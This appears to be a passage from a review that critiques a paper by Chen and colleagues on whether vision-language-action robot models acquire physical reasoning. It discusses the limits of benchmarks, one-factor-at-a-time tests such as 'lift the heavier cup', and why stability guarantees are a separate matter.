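They doubt this because VLA models start from networks trained on images and text. That data shows what a cup looks like but not what happens when a robot lifts it.

Success rates cannot settle whether such a proof is worth having, because policies with equal scores can behave differently on untested objects. If every cup in a benchmark weighs between 200 and 300 grams, a policy that always squeezes with 5 newtons can score 100%, and so can one that adjusts its grip to the weight. With two fingers and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 5-newton grip holds about 500 grams, so the first policy would drop a one-kilogram cup, while the second could squeeze harder.

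Chen and colleagues describe three questions that current benchmarks leave open. The first is whether a success came from understanding the task, from physical skill or from test conditions that resembled the training data. The second is whether the policy's ability came from the image-and-text training or from robot data. The third is whether robot training has destroyed an earlier ability to recognise impossible or unsafe requests, which the benchmarks cannot show because they contain only feasible instructions.

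The proposed remedy is to vary one factor at a time. A tester first changes the mass or friction while keeping the instruction and type of object fixed, then changes the instruction while keeping the physics fixed. Telling the robot to "lift the heavier cup" when two cups look alike tests whether it can connect a word to a property it has to discover by touch.

The argument about success rates is sound, but the title overstates what the paper shows. Chen and colleagues say that the assumption is testable in principle, and their proposed tests need no access to the model's internals, so "cannot be verified" means only that current benchmarks do not verify it.

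Even that is partly out of date. *From Intention to Execution* tested the two abilities separately on 50 simulated tasks. VLA models often showed the right intention but executed it poorly in unfamiliar situations. This supports the suspicion that semantic skill does not bring physical skill with it, and shows that researchers can already measure part of the difference. In LIBERO-Plus, π0 failed nearly every run when only the arm's starting pose changed, which is hard to attribute to a misunderstood instruction.

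The claim that current designs cannot acquire physical context is also too strong. Images and text may not reveal a cup's mass, but developers then train VLA models on robot demonstrations, in which people respond to weight and friction. Some models also receive joint measurements, which can change when the arm lifts something heavy. The proposed tests could help show whether the models use this information well, which is an open question.

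For safety near people, physical reasoning and stability are separate issues. The balancing robot uses a fixed gain and doesn't reason about physics, yet its stability can be proved in one line. A VLA model could pass every heavier-cup test and still oscillate when its commands arrive late. The tests would show which changes in mass or friction make a robot fail, but guaranteeing a limit on its motion would still require a separate proof or an enforced cap.
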